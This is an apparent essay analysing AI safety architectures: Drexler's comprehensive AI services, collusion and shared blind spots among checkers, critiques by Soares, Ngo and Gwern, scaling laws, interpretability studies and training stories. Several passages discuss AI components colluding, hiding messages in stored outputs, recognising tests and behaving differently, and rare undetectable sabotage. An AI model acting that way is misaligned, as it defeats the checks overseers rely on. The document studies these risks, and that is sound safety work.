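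The interface, the generator and the scorer each have a narrow task, and none is meant to improve itself or steer the state of the world. Drexler argues that optimisation keeps them narrow, because off-task activity uses time and computing power and developers select for efficiency. This is convincing for large diversions. But if a component spent a millionth of its computation on something else, the loss would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. A behaviour that appeared only in rare circumstances would use even less, so selection for efficiency could easily leave both in place.

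The final choice raises another problem, because an adviser can get results by manipulating the client. Let *p* be the probability that the client follows the advice, *V* the value of the outcome if so, and *V*₀ the value if not. An adviser optimised for results maximises

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀

and can raise its score by raising *p*. Take *V*₀ as zero. A sound plan worth 10, plainly described, might persuade half of all clients and score 5. A worse plan worth 6, with a seductive pitch, might persuade 95 percent and score 5.7. Drexler proposes optimising for *V* alone, the value of the outcome on condition that the client accepts. The sound plan then wins by 10 to 6, and the adviser gains nothing from the pitch.

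The proposal works if developers calculate *V* from a model of what the plan would do for any client, but less well if they estimate it from the records of clients who accepted. A diet that only healthy people can stick to will have healthy followers, so an adviser trained on these records could improve its score by discouraging people who are likely to do badly. Drexler also points out that if advisers compete for customers, the market rewards appeal whatever the developers optimise, much as it rewards attention-grabbing news stories that turn out to be false.

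### Why the parts would not conspire

A critic of the footbridge is useful only if it reports the faults it finds. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect capable systems to cooperate with each other against their users, in which case more critics would add no safety. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile, and lists five conditions that disrupt it:

- There are many systems.
- A single defector can spoil the plot.
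- The systems have different histories and opposing objectives.
- Each decision is a one-off, and the others cannot observe most of what each system does.
- The systems lack common knowledge of their situation.

He adds that good engineering tends to produce these conditions anyway. Developers use several different proposers to get better answers and several different critics to catch bad ones. They can run fixed copies that retain nothing from earlier problems, and give each copy only the information its task requires.

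Suppose any one of twenty critics can stop a plan, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of going along with a deception. All twenty would go along with it only about 1 percent of the time. But if the twenty are identical copies of one model looking at the same information, they will tend to decide alike, and the chance that all of them go along stays close to 80 percent. Most of the protection therefore comes from the third condition.

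Some theorists imagine systems so capable that they would infer each other's existence and cooperate without communicating. Drexler answers in a footnote that such systems would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including hostile judges, and would conclude that deception was too risky. This answer again relies on real diversity among the systems. In later comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Drexler wrote that dismissing promising approaches over collusion "calls for something like a theorem". That is a fair demand of someone who wants researchers to abandon the idea, but under Drexler's stricter rule for designs, supporters of the idea also need positive evidence.

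The argument also depends on the assumption that developers can control what information reaches each system in training and in use. The design service makes this hard. Its library carries material from one job to the next, so a generator could leave a pattern in a stored design for a later copy to recognise, even though neither copy keeps any memory between jobs. The models of human approval need broad knowledge of people and institutions, which makes it difficult to keep them from learning about their own general circumstances.

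Drexler also accepts that the models that generate and test proposals may exchange messages no person can read, because ordinary language is too limited for engineering. He relies instead on inspecting the resulting plans, which have to specify concrete actions. He calls it "an interesting question" how to train systems not to hide messages in their outputs. An engineer might rewrite every entry in the library in a standard form that has no room for hidden patterns, but the 2019 report does not include such a step.

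### Three checkers with a shared blind spot

Drexler restated his position on AI Prospects in January 2026, writing that trustworthiness emerges from "task and governance structures", without guarantees that every component is reliable, and that in a robust structure "no component is critical". A January 2025 post is titled *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The sympathetic guide *How and why to read Drexler on AI* makes the milder claim that many safety properties could come more from the system's design than from the alignment of its parts. Drexler still presents the work as conditional analysis, so refuting it takes a reason to think the structure would fail, not just a forecast that companies will ignore it.

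Arithmetic gives a partial test. Suppose three checkers examine every proposed design, any of them can reject it, and each misses 5 percent of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so about 125 of every million faulty designs would get through.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a mistake in a textbook from which all three learned. Each checker still misses 50,000 of the million faulty designs. But 5,000 of these fool all three together, and the other 45,000 overlap only by chance, which adds about 90. Roughly 5,090 designs get through, or 1 in 196. In general, with *n* checkers that each miss a fraction *q* of faults, of which a share β has a common cause,

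*P*(all miss) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*n*

The second term shrinks rapidly as developers add checkers, while the first does not change at all.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Three checkers all miss | Ten checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 196 | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |

The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause fools either every checker or none, but a real one might fool two out of three. It also assumes that faults occur at random. A powerful search tends to exploit errors in whatever scores its results, so faults that all the checkers miss could be much more frequent in the designs the generator submits than the model implies.

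Even so, three checkers that share a tenth of their misses do about ten times better than one, so Drexler is right that a whole can be more reliable than its parts. But three independent checkers would do 400 times better than one. A diagram of the architecture doesn't show this difference, which comes from how developers made the checkers. If all of them learned from the same data, that data is a critical component, even though no single checker is.

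Collusion and shared error also need different remedies. Cutting off communication between the critics prevents them from negotiating, but it doesn't correct a mistake they have all learned. In his comments, Drexler suggests that developers could prompt a single strong model to play many diverse and temporary roles. That would be cheap and might produce useful disagreement, but all the roles would run on the same weights and so could share the same mistakes.

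Adding checkers also means rejecting more good designs. If each one independently rejects 5 percent of good designs, three together reject 14 percent and ten reject 40 percent. People must then either review the rejected designs or relax the rule that any one checker can stop a plan, and Drexler's argument about collusion relies on that rule.

### Too weak or too dangerous

In July 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote an objection addressed to an "Imaginary Eric", warning that he might be misrepresenting the real one. He expects that if engineers split AI into separate services, either the services will lack "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a capable AI to pursue what its makers intend. He bases this on his expectation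 of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not.

Drexler replied to Soares's objection in a comment thread, where he misattributed it to "GTP-Nate", a language model's imitation of Soares that someone had posted there. He said that he does not assume limited intelligence anywhere. The components may work at a superintelligent level, and the structure is meant to keep them from colluding. In effect, he accepts that a component may have an unsolved alignment problem and relies on the other components to keep it in check. This answers the charge of weakness, but it answers the charge about alignment only to the extent that the argument about collusion and independent checking holds.

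Another commenter asked what such systems could do to prevent a disaster involving more dangerous AI six months later. Drexler would use them for engineering, strategic planning and mock attacks, to build strong physical defences before any hostile system exists. Soares doubts there would be time, because he expects less restricted systems to get out of control first. Neither can settle this disagreement by analysing the architecture, because it depends on who builds which systems and when.

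After discussing the model with Drexler several times, Richard Ngo described the same worry as a trade-off in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, while a combination of less powerful ones is less able to compete with a single agent. Ngo's version is easier to examine because it allows for a middle range, where a service might be strong enough to be useful and still weak enough, or well enough checked, to be safe. This range very probably exists for a footbridge but may not for running a large company. Neither critic shows where it ends.

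Ngo doubts that people can divide every task among separate services. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He accepts that an AI may have modules, but he objects to requiring people to specify the modules' roles and connections, or even to understand them, since training often produces better arrangements by itself. Combining the services is also more efficient if many of them need the same faculties.

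In 2019 Drexler asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. Large language models have since shown such an advantage, because a single network now translates, writes code and gives advice, and what it learns for one task helps with others. This supports Ngo's position. Drexler, writing on AI Prospects, correctly notes that systems with several components, which developers build around these networks, have become dominant. But the division into services that he relies on is now mostly in the surrounding software, and the services themselves often share a model.

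Ngo's most serious objection concerns the service that coordinates the others. To handle arbitrary new tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world, skill at planning, and enough time to carry out long projects. If it had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Unlike the coordinator of the footbridge project, which can stop when the council has its drawings, the coordinator of a company has no natural stopping point. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services as well. If so, they disagree about whether the result could compete. Ngo also expects companies to remove people who no longer improve on the AI's decisions, and perhaps to give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

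Despite his doubts, Ngo found CAIS valuable as a research agenda. He thought it worth studying how safe or dangerous systems made of bounded modules would be, and he expected services to replace people in most difficult jobs well before any single AI could do everything.

### The pull towards agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. One economic reason is that waiting for people slows decisions. If a person accounts for half the time needed to reach a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed. Customers also prefer systems that deliver the result they want, as a driver would prefer a car that drives itself to one that only gives directions.

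Drexler concedes this for fast "tactical" decisions, such as steering a car or launching a defensive missile. He argues that strategy is different because quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Suppose a firm takes 90 days to draft a strategy and its directors take one day to choose. Cutting out the directors would save about 1 percent of the time. But if AI makes drafting a hundred times faster, it takes less than a day, and the directors account for more than half the total. The pressure to remove them therefore grows as the services improve. Drexler notes that a person in a hurry could scan a list of good options and choose quickly. That would save time, but it would be a much weaker check.

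Gwern gives chess as an example of people going from helping to hindering. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but from around 2007 human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. The comparison fits tasks with an agreed and measurable goal, but it fits the footbridge less well because the council's choice partly determines what counts as a good bridge.

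Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to learn from, how long to compute or which experiment to run can learn more with fewer resources. An agent can behave like a tool by not acting, so once it has enough experience to know when to do that, it should never perform worse than a tool. Much of this is compatible with CAIS, because Drexler's development services also choose data and search for better network structures, and each such choice can be a bounded task. The argument is a problem for CAIS only where the best results require one system to keep acting in the world and learning over a long period. Gwern compares agents and tools only on performance, however, and a system that performs better may still be more dangerous.

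*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that laboratories are trying to make their systems more like agents because users want it. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. Drexler, by contrast, writes on AI Prospects that the "agentic" workflows in current products organise task-focused behaviour. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing whether anything in such a system has goals that extend beyond the end of its task.

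### How the proposal scores

CAIS does best on the fifth of the six design tests, which requires a clear function and stated conditions. The design service takes a request and delivers options within limits on time and resources, and Drexler states which conditions make collusion harder. The function of the whole pool of services, to provide any service at all, is too open-ended to test in the same way.

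Drexler only partly specifies the structure of comprehensive AI services. The design service has named subtasks in a definite order, but he does not say how many critics there should be, what happens when they disagree, who may add to the library, or how much time and computing power each part receives. The wider model is even less detailed. He lists "abstract and concrete models of structured AI systems" among the topics for further inquiry, so he does not claim to have supplied them.

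The proposal fails the second and third tests, validated models and adequate margins, for now. Drexler argues from software engineering, human organisations and the pressure for efficiency, and suggests limiting opaque components from outside by controlling their information and resources. These are sensible reasons to try the approach, but they don't provide a predicted rate at which dangerous plans would get through. Without one, nobody can say whether the margin is large enough. In the example with three checkers, the rate of missed faults changes about fortyfold when the share of common misses goes from zero to a tenth. The result is much more sensitive to that share than the two-stage rocket was to the weight of its tanks.

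Parts of the design may be incompatible. The argument about collusion relies on systems with no memory and little information about their circumstances, but the design service has a permanent library and models of what people want. Long projects also need some form of coordinator, and *Reframing Superintelligence* does not show how to keep one bounded while it manages everything else.

It is hard to name a finding that would refute CAIS as a whole, partly because Drexler defines the services to include any that developers can build, even the service of building AGI agents. An agent therefore can't have an ability that CAIS doesn't cover unless CAIS is infeasible or incoherent. Narrower claims are easier to refute. Suppose a town accepts the bridge service on condition that at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous designs gets past three checkers, each of which misses 5 percent of them. In the simple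 model, the service fails this condition if common causes account for more than about 1.8 percent of the misses. A designer could put that limit in the specification, and someone else could try to measure the actual share.

Drexler himself identifies the largest gap in the design. He warns that connected services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, because "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents". Suppose one service writes headlines, a second records which ones people click, and a third retrains the first on those results every night. Each job ends within hours and has no aim beyond itself. After a year, the headlines may be very good at keeping readers anxious and coming back, as if something had planned it. Limiting each job does not prevent this, because the effects accumulate across jobs, in the model's weights and in the readers' habits.

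Drexler calls tendencies that arise from local incentives in this way "tropisms" and distinguishes them from the will of an agent. The distinction is reasonable, but a tropism can still do harm. He calls for designers to study what makes combined services stable and transparent, and for theorists of agency to study which combinations might begin to act like agents. He does not propose a rule for telling in advance which connections between services are safe.

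## Why learned components resist this kind of analysis

CAIS fell short on validated models and safety margins, and other architectures that depend on trained networks have the same problems, for three separate reasons. Nobody can examine a network's weights before training sets them. A claim that a system is safe has a different logical form from a claim that it can do a job. Engineers have no agreed unit for a safety margin in a model's behaviour.

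### A part without a drawing

An engineer can predict how a gear will behave from its design. If a gear with 20 teeth drives one with 60, the larger gear turns at a third of the speed, and the engineer can use the shape of the teeth and the strength of the steel to calculate what load would break a tooth. Developers know a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but they have no validated theory for predicting the trained network's behaviour from them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

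The training recipe determines the weights exactly if developers fix the random starting values, the order of the data and every rounding step. But the only known way to find those weights is to carry out the training run. An engineer can simulate a gear without making one, but a full simulation of a training run produces the model itself. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²³ operations.

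Once the weights exist, the developers have an advantage over the gear's designer, because they can run the model exactly, on any input, and record every number inside it.

Two versions of a learned component can behave very differently even when they share a design and training data. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen took a language model called BERT and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same data and differed only in random details such as the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other, the worst version got none right and the best got 66 percent.

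### What scaling laws predict

One property of an untrained network is predictable. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the average loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of text fragments in training. The constant 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion fragments. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments, which take roughly the same amount of computing, the formula gives 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, and it beat Gopher on most tests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most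 a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

This is good engineering by the standards of the rocket equation, although the formula is a fitted curve that nobody has derived from deeper principles, and a later re-analysis of the same data gave somewhat different constants. Its main weakness as a guide to safety is that it predicts an average. If a behaviour affects a fraction *f* of the text and changes the loss there by δ, the average changes by *f*δ. If the prediction is accurate to 0.01, even a behaviour that changes the loss by 10 wherever it appears, an enormous amount, would have to affect one fragment in a thousand to be detectable in the average. A model that sabotaged the code of one customer in a million would have practically the same loss as one that never did.

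The formula also covers only the first stage of training, before developers shape how the model answers people. Particular skills are harder to predict than loss. OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But on another task, models had to judge whether a bet was wise given its odds and not merely its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

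### One good design and every bad case

To show that some rocket can reach orbit, Tsiolkovsky needed one design *d* that works:

∃*d*: works(*d*)

A safety claim about an AI system *s* has to cover every situation *x* in the set *X* that the system may meet:

∀*x* ∈ *X*: no harm(*s*, *x*)

If nobody has trained the system yet, the claim also has to cover every set of weights *w* that the training might produce for the architecture *A*:

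∀*w* ∈ *W*, ∀*x* ∈ *X*: no harm(*A*_w, *x*)

Someone who proposes a safe architecture is therefore still claiming that at least one such *A* exists, but this existence claim contains two universal claims.

Rocket designers also have to show that a claim holds in every case, such as that a tank will survive every gust of wind up to some limit. One calculation can cover all the gusts, because a tank that survives the strongest will survive the weaker ones. Emails to the online shop's assistant can't be ranked this way. A model that handles a long, furious email correctly may fail on a short, polite one, and even if emails are 50 words long and use only a thousand different words, there are up to 10^150 of them.

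Drexler's lower bounds on performance don't help here, because they set no upper limit on harm. A system that reads scans better than any doctor may still go badly wrong on a damaged scan. Tests for harm also give only lower bounds. If the worst result in a thousand trials was a mistaken refund of 30 dollars, the worst possible result is at least 30 dollars. The designer needs an upper limit, and a good record on the tested inputs cannot establish one for the rest.

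Statistics can partly fill the gap. If *n* randomly chosen trials produce no failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million emails without a failure. This assumes that future emails come from the same mix as the test, which isn't true of a fraudster's emails. If one wording in a million obtains an improper refund, honest customers will rarely use it, but a fraudster who can try drafts on a copy of the model will look for it and then use it every time.

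### A margin in what unit?

The molecular arm had a stiffness in newtons per metre and a tolerance in nanometres, and an engineer could use one to calculate a limit on the other. Several quantities could serve this purpose for a learned component.

| Possible margin | Where it works | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million inputs | Inputs like those in the test | New users or hostile ones change the mix |
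| Smallest change to an image that alters the answer | Blurred or slightly altered pictures | In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning |
| Hours that experts need to break the safeguards | Attackers no better than the testers | Once someone publishes a trick, others can use it in minutes |
| Gap between the model's ability and what a harmful act requires | Weak models | The gap closes as models improve |

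For some image classifiers, mathematicians can prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the answer. This margin is the closest equivalent in a learned component to the stiffness of a material. Nobody has a comparable measure of distance between requests to an assistant, and two emails that differ by one word may call for opposite actions.

Even with a unit, designers would need to know how wrong their estimate might be. The two-stage rocket was convincing because it would still have flown if its empty stages weighed twice the estimate, and engineers had built enough tanks to know that an error of that size was unlikely. Developers of neural networks have no comparable record of how failure rates predicted before training compare with actual ones. They also lack a reliable way to add a safety margin. Making the arm's wall a third thicker more than doubles its stiffness,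 but developers have no general law for how much safer a network becomes when they add examples of good behaviour to its training data.

### Alloys and drugs that nobody could derive

*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who seems to have exaggerated when he wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Engineers and doctors have relied on the measured effects of materials and drugs before anyone could explain them. In 1906 the German metallurgist Alfred Wilm found that an aluminium alloy containing copper and magnesium hardened by itself over several days. Manufacturers built airships from it during the First World War, but X-ray studies didn't reveal the tiny clusters of copper atoms responsible until 1938. Doctors had recommended aspirin for about seventy years before John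 Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

A designer can also treat an existing model as a part with fixed weights and a measured error rate. In one respect the model is a better part than a metal bar, because its copies are identical and no two bars are. McCoy's 100 versions show that the measurements apply only to those exact weights, so a model trained again by the same procedure needs its own tests.

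An alloy's strength depends on a few conditions that engineers can list and test in combination, such as load, temperature, corrosion and the number of load cycles. Drug testing is a closer comparison for learned components, because people are more complicated than alloys. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of missing it. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approving them. That is reasonable because each failure harms one patient, but it is much less reasonable for an AI system if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

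Steel behaves the same in a laboratory as in a bridge, but a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so its test results may not predict its behaviour in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns the numbers inside a model into text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, this text showed signs that the model recognised a test 16 percent of the time, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent on a popular set of coding problems and below 1 percent in real conversations with users. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, reports that suppressing a model's internal signs of being in a test could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

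The comparison with alloys therefore supports designs that use an existing model on familiar and fairly low-stakes work. It doesn't support designs that depend on a model nobody has trained, because Wilm could measure his alloy only after he had made it.

### Limits around an opaque part

Drexler anticipated much of this problem. In a section of his 2019 report, he accepts that deep learning is opaque and may stay so, but argues that designers can still control a component from outside by limiting its information, resources and tasks.

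The argument about information is the strongest because it has an exact counterpart in mathematics. Let *Z* be a secret, *X* everything the component receives in training and in use, and *f* whatever calculation it performs. Then

*I*(*Z*; *f*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *X*)

where *I* measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. No calculation can add information about the secret that the inputs did not contain. If a random 40-bit access code never influenced the inputs, the component's chance of guessing it is one in about a trillion, whatever its weights are. Nor can it pass the code to another component, however cleverly the two of them encode their messages. This is a universal claim about a network that nobody has trained, and it comes with a unit.

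Dangerous knowledge is seldom as arbitrary as a random code, so a capable model can infer much of what its makers left out. Drexler concedes that inference blurs the limits on a model's knowledge but says it doesn't remove them, since nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that contained no language. That is true, but a model might well infer how to make a poison from ordinary chemistry textbooks. The argument therefore works only if designers know what can be inferred from the training data as well as what is in it.

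He also suggests distillation, in which developers train a small model to copy a large one on a single task, so that the small one has little room for anything else. A model with 100 million 16-bit weights can hold at most 200 megabytes. This limit is firm, but it is far too high if the instructions that worry the designers fit into a few kilobytes.

Drexler writes that abilities far from a system's purpose will be "reliably absent", so a translation system, for example, would not be able to steer vehicles. This fairly described the translation systems of 2019. Today, many developers translate with a general model that can also write code and plan a journey, and only the request keeps it on the task. A designer could avoid these extra abilities by training a narrow translation model on selected data, but its translations would probably be somewhat worse.

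He also proposes monitoring which services a system calls. A program that organises food production would have good reason to call a cooking service, but a call to one that synthesises nerve poisons would set off an alarm. Developers could strengthen this check by giving a component good external tools during training, which would make it less likely to develop the same abilities internally and keep its use of them visible. The alarm works only if the dangerous ability is in a separate service, and a general model may not need to call one.

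Limits at the boundary give firm results for leaks, running time and memory, but they do much less to prevent harm through the permitted output. If a component may only choose one of eight bridge designs, each choice carries three bits, so leaking a megabyte would take about 2.7 million choices, but a single choice could select a bridge that falls down. Drexler doesn't claim that any of these measures is necessary or sufficient, and leaves later developers to decide which to use.

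### Software that people can read

Programmers can sometimes limit the harm a model can do by relying on the code around it instead of analyzing its weights. Suppose the shop's programmers cap the total of all automatic refunds at 2,000 dollars a day. Then the shop can lose no more than that each day through automatic refunds, whatever the model's weights are and whatever emails arrive. The programmers can establish this limit before anyone has trained the model.

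They must assume that the code is correct and that the model has no other way to move money. The harm must also be something that code can count. If a customer writes that the boiler smells of gas and the assistant replies that it is safe to leave it on, the reply goes through the same software, but no short program can recognise that it is deadly. The shop could have a second model check the replies, but that model is also a learned component with an unknown failure rate.

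Designers can also keep a system's plans in readable form. A single pass through a network performs a limited amount of computation, so a long project needs somewhere to store intermediate results, and designers can require this to be a text file that people can inspect. Such an agent is much easier to supervise than one whose planning happens entirely in its weights. The method assumes that the text is a complete and accurate record of the planning, which is doubtful for short chains of reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selected a rhyme before it began the line that would end with it. The researchers had to look inside the model to find this, because nothing in the poem showed it.

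### Reading a finished model

If researchers could recover a clear design from trained weights, they could inspect it much as engineers inspect a drawing. Recovering one is difficult partly because a single neuron, a small unit inside the network, often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

Lindsey and colleagues worked around this by training a substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Each feature is rarely active and often matches a recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains how to draw a graph of the features that lead to an answer. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They then replaced the original model's representation of Texas with that of California, and it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence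 that the intermediate step exists.

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an account of the same research, a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. Such examples show that a mechanism is present in some situations, but a safety case must show that a dangerous mechanism is absent from all of them.

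To make the network itself simpler, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One of them, which closes a quotation with the matching mark, has nine connections.

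Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers saw that a very long list would dilute this average, predicted that the model would then close a nested list wrongly, and found that it did. A test with only short lists would have missed the fault. The same method also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is close to exploratory engineering, since the researchers derived a failure from a mechanism and then confirmed it.

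Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way or to interpret existing ones fully with their method. Many of the nonzero weights in a sparse model also remain hard to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They accepted a rule only if it also worked on new text. They found acceptable rules for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones.

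In an essay in the autumn of 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that ordinary networks had always been more legible than they seemed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the example of a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings.

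Cammarata and his colleagues followed with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an open model with 35 billion weights. AI agents wrote short descriptions of its neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When a neuron was removed, predictions based on its description repaired 73 percent of the damage that this kind of repair could fix.

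These are the most encouraging figures so far for a model of useful size, but they are compatible with Hilton's. Random text is an easy comparison, and the repair covers only the moments when a neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues justify this focus by showing that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in most of the neurons raises the loss by only 2.9 percent. By DeepMind's formula, the loss of a model the size of Chinchilla (the 70-billion-weight model that beat Gopher) would rise by roughly the same amount if its makers trained it on about a third as much text. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the removed activations contribute a fair amount to the model's predictions, and a rare dangerous behaviour could depend on them.

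The tool that turns internal numbers into text is more direct. One copy of the model describes the numbers in words, a second copy reconstructs the numbers from those words, and training favours descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic tested the tool on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. Auditors who had the tool but no access to the training data found the motive only 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without the tool. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, and producing them takes too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training.

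*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that takes less work. The researchers calculate how a small change in each layer would, on average, affect the words the model might output later. This gives them a list of words the model is disposed to output. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". However, the method can't read most of the model's features, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. So although finding "trick" on the list is good evidence of a problem, its absence is much weaker evidence that there is none.

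### From one model to the next

All these methods start from finished weights. If a model's owners could read it perfectly, they would know what they had made and could decide whether to deploy it. They still would not know what the next training run would produce, and they would have to read the model again after a substantial retraining.

To predict how an unbuilt model would behave, researchers would need regularities that hold across models. The bracket trick is a small example. Gao and colleagues found the fault in a sparse model, and it also appeared in ordinary ones. They think the same basic circuits may plausibly recur in models of many sizes, and would like to look for them by building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3. A catalogue of such circuits could help researchers predict how new networks would behave, somewhat as tables of measured strengths helped engineers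 predict how alloys would perform.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare this work to biology more than to engineering, because the mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. Biologists can confidently predict that the next mammal discovered will have a four-chambered heart, but they are much less sure how it will behave when cornered, and safety depends mostly on predicting behavior of that kind. Until researchers find regularities that let them do so, developers who want to say anything about a model before it exists have to argue from how it will be trained, in what researchers call a training story.

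## Assessing a training plan when the product cannot be specified

Developers who cannot inspect a model in advance can still examine the plan for making it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven such plans by asking four questions about each:

1. Outer alignment: if the model really tried to achieve the objective that developers train it on, would we like the result?
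2. Inner alignment: why would training produce a model that tries to achieve that objective, and not some other model that scores just as well?
3. Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this training without losing the lead?
4. Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI?

Hubinger included competitiveness because a plan can be safe and still achieve nothing. Doing nothing, for example, is safe in that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves everyone else's AI as dangerous as before.

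One of the eleven plans imitates evolution. Developers train agents together in a simulated world that rewards honesty, cooperation and accepting correction, and then search the finished agents for signs of deception. On outer alignment, Hubinger worries that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with people. On inner alignment, he thinks the search could well catch an agent that had learned a slightly wrong goal, but probably not one that was trying to fool the search.

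In another plan, called imitative amplification, a person answers hard questions with a model's help. To judge whether a bridge will stand, the person might ask the model smaller questions about the steel, the wind and the foundations. Developers train the model to imitate the person's final answers, give the person the improved model, and repeat. With perfect training, the model would answer like a huge tree of people consulting one another. Outer alignment then depends on how such a tree would behave, which is easier to think about than a society of simulated agents. Performance could suffer if some problems need a flash of insight that smaller questions can't replace. Inner alignment again relies on somebody looking inside the model and noticing trouble in time.

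### Goal and rationale

In 2021 Hubinger proposed a fuller format, the training story. It consists of a training goal, which describes the model that developers want, and a training rationale, which explains why training would produce it. Each has two parts:

- Specification (goal): what the model should be doing internally, beyond how it should behave.
- Desirability (goal): why a model of that kind would be safe and useful.
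- Constraints (rationale): what any model must satisfy to come out of this training, such as scoring well on the data.
- Nudges (rationale): what would lead training to the intended model and not to another that meets the same constraints.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) tell such a story about language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They first list what a capable language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator of human writers, and a deceptive agent seeking power. Their goal is a model that only predicts what text the world would produce. People could use it to predict, for example, what a good researcher would write after a year on a problem. Their rationale is that prediction is a simple objective, so this training seems relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and tools for inspecting networks might deal with the remaining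 risk. They judge a deceptive agent relatively unlikely without having measured how often this training produces one.

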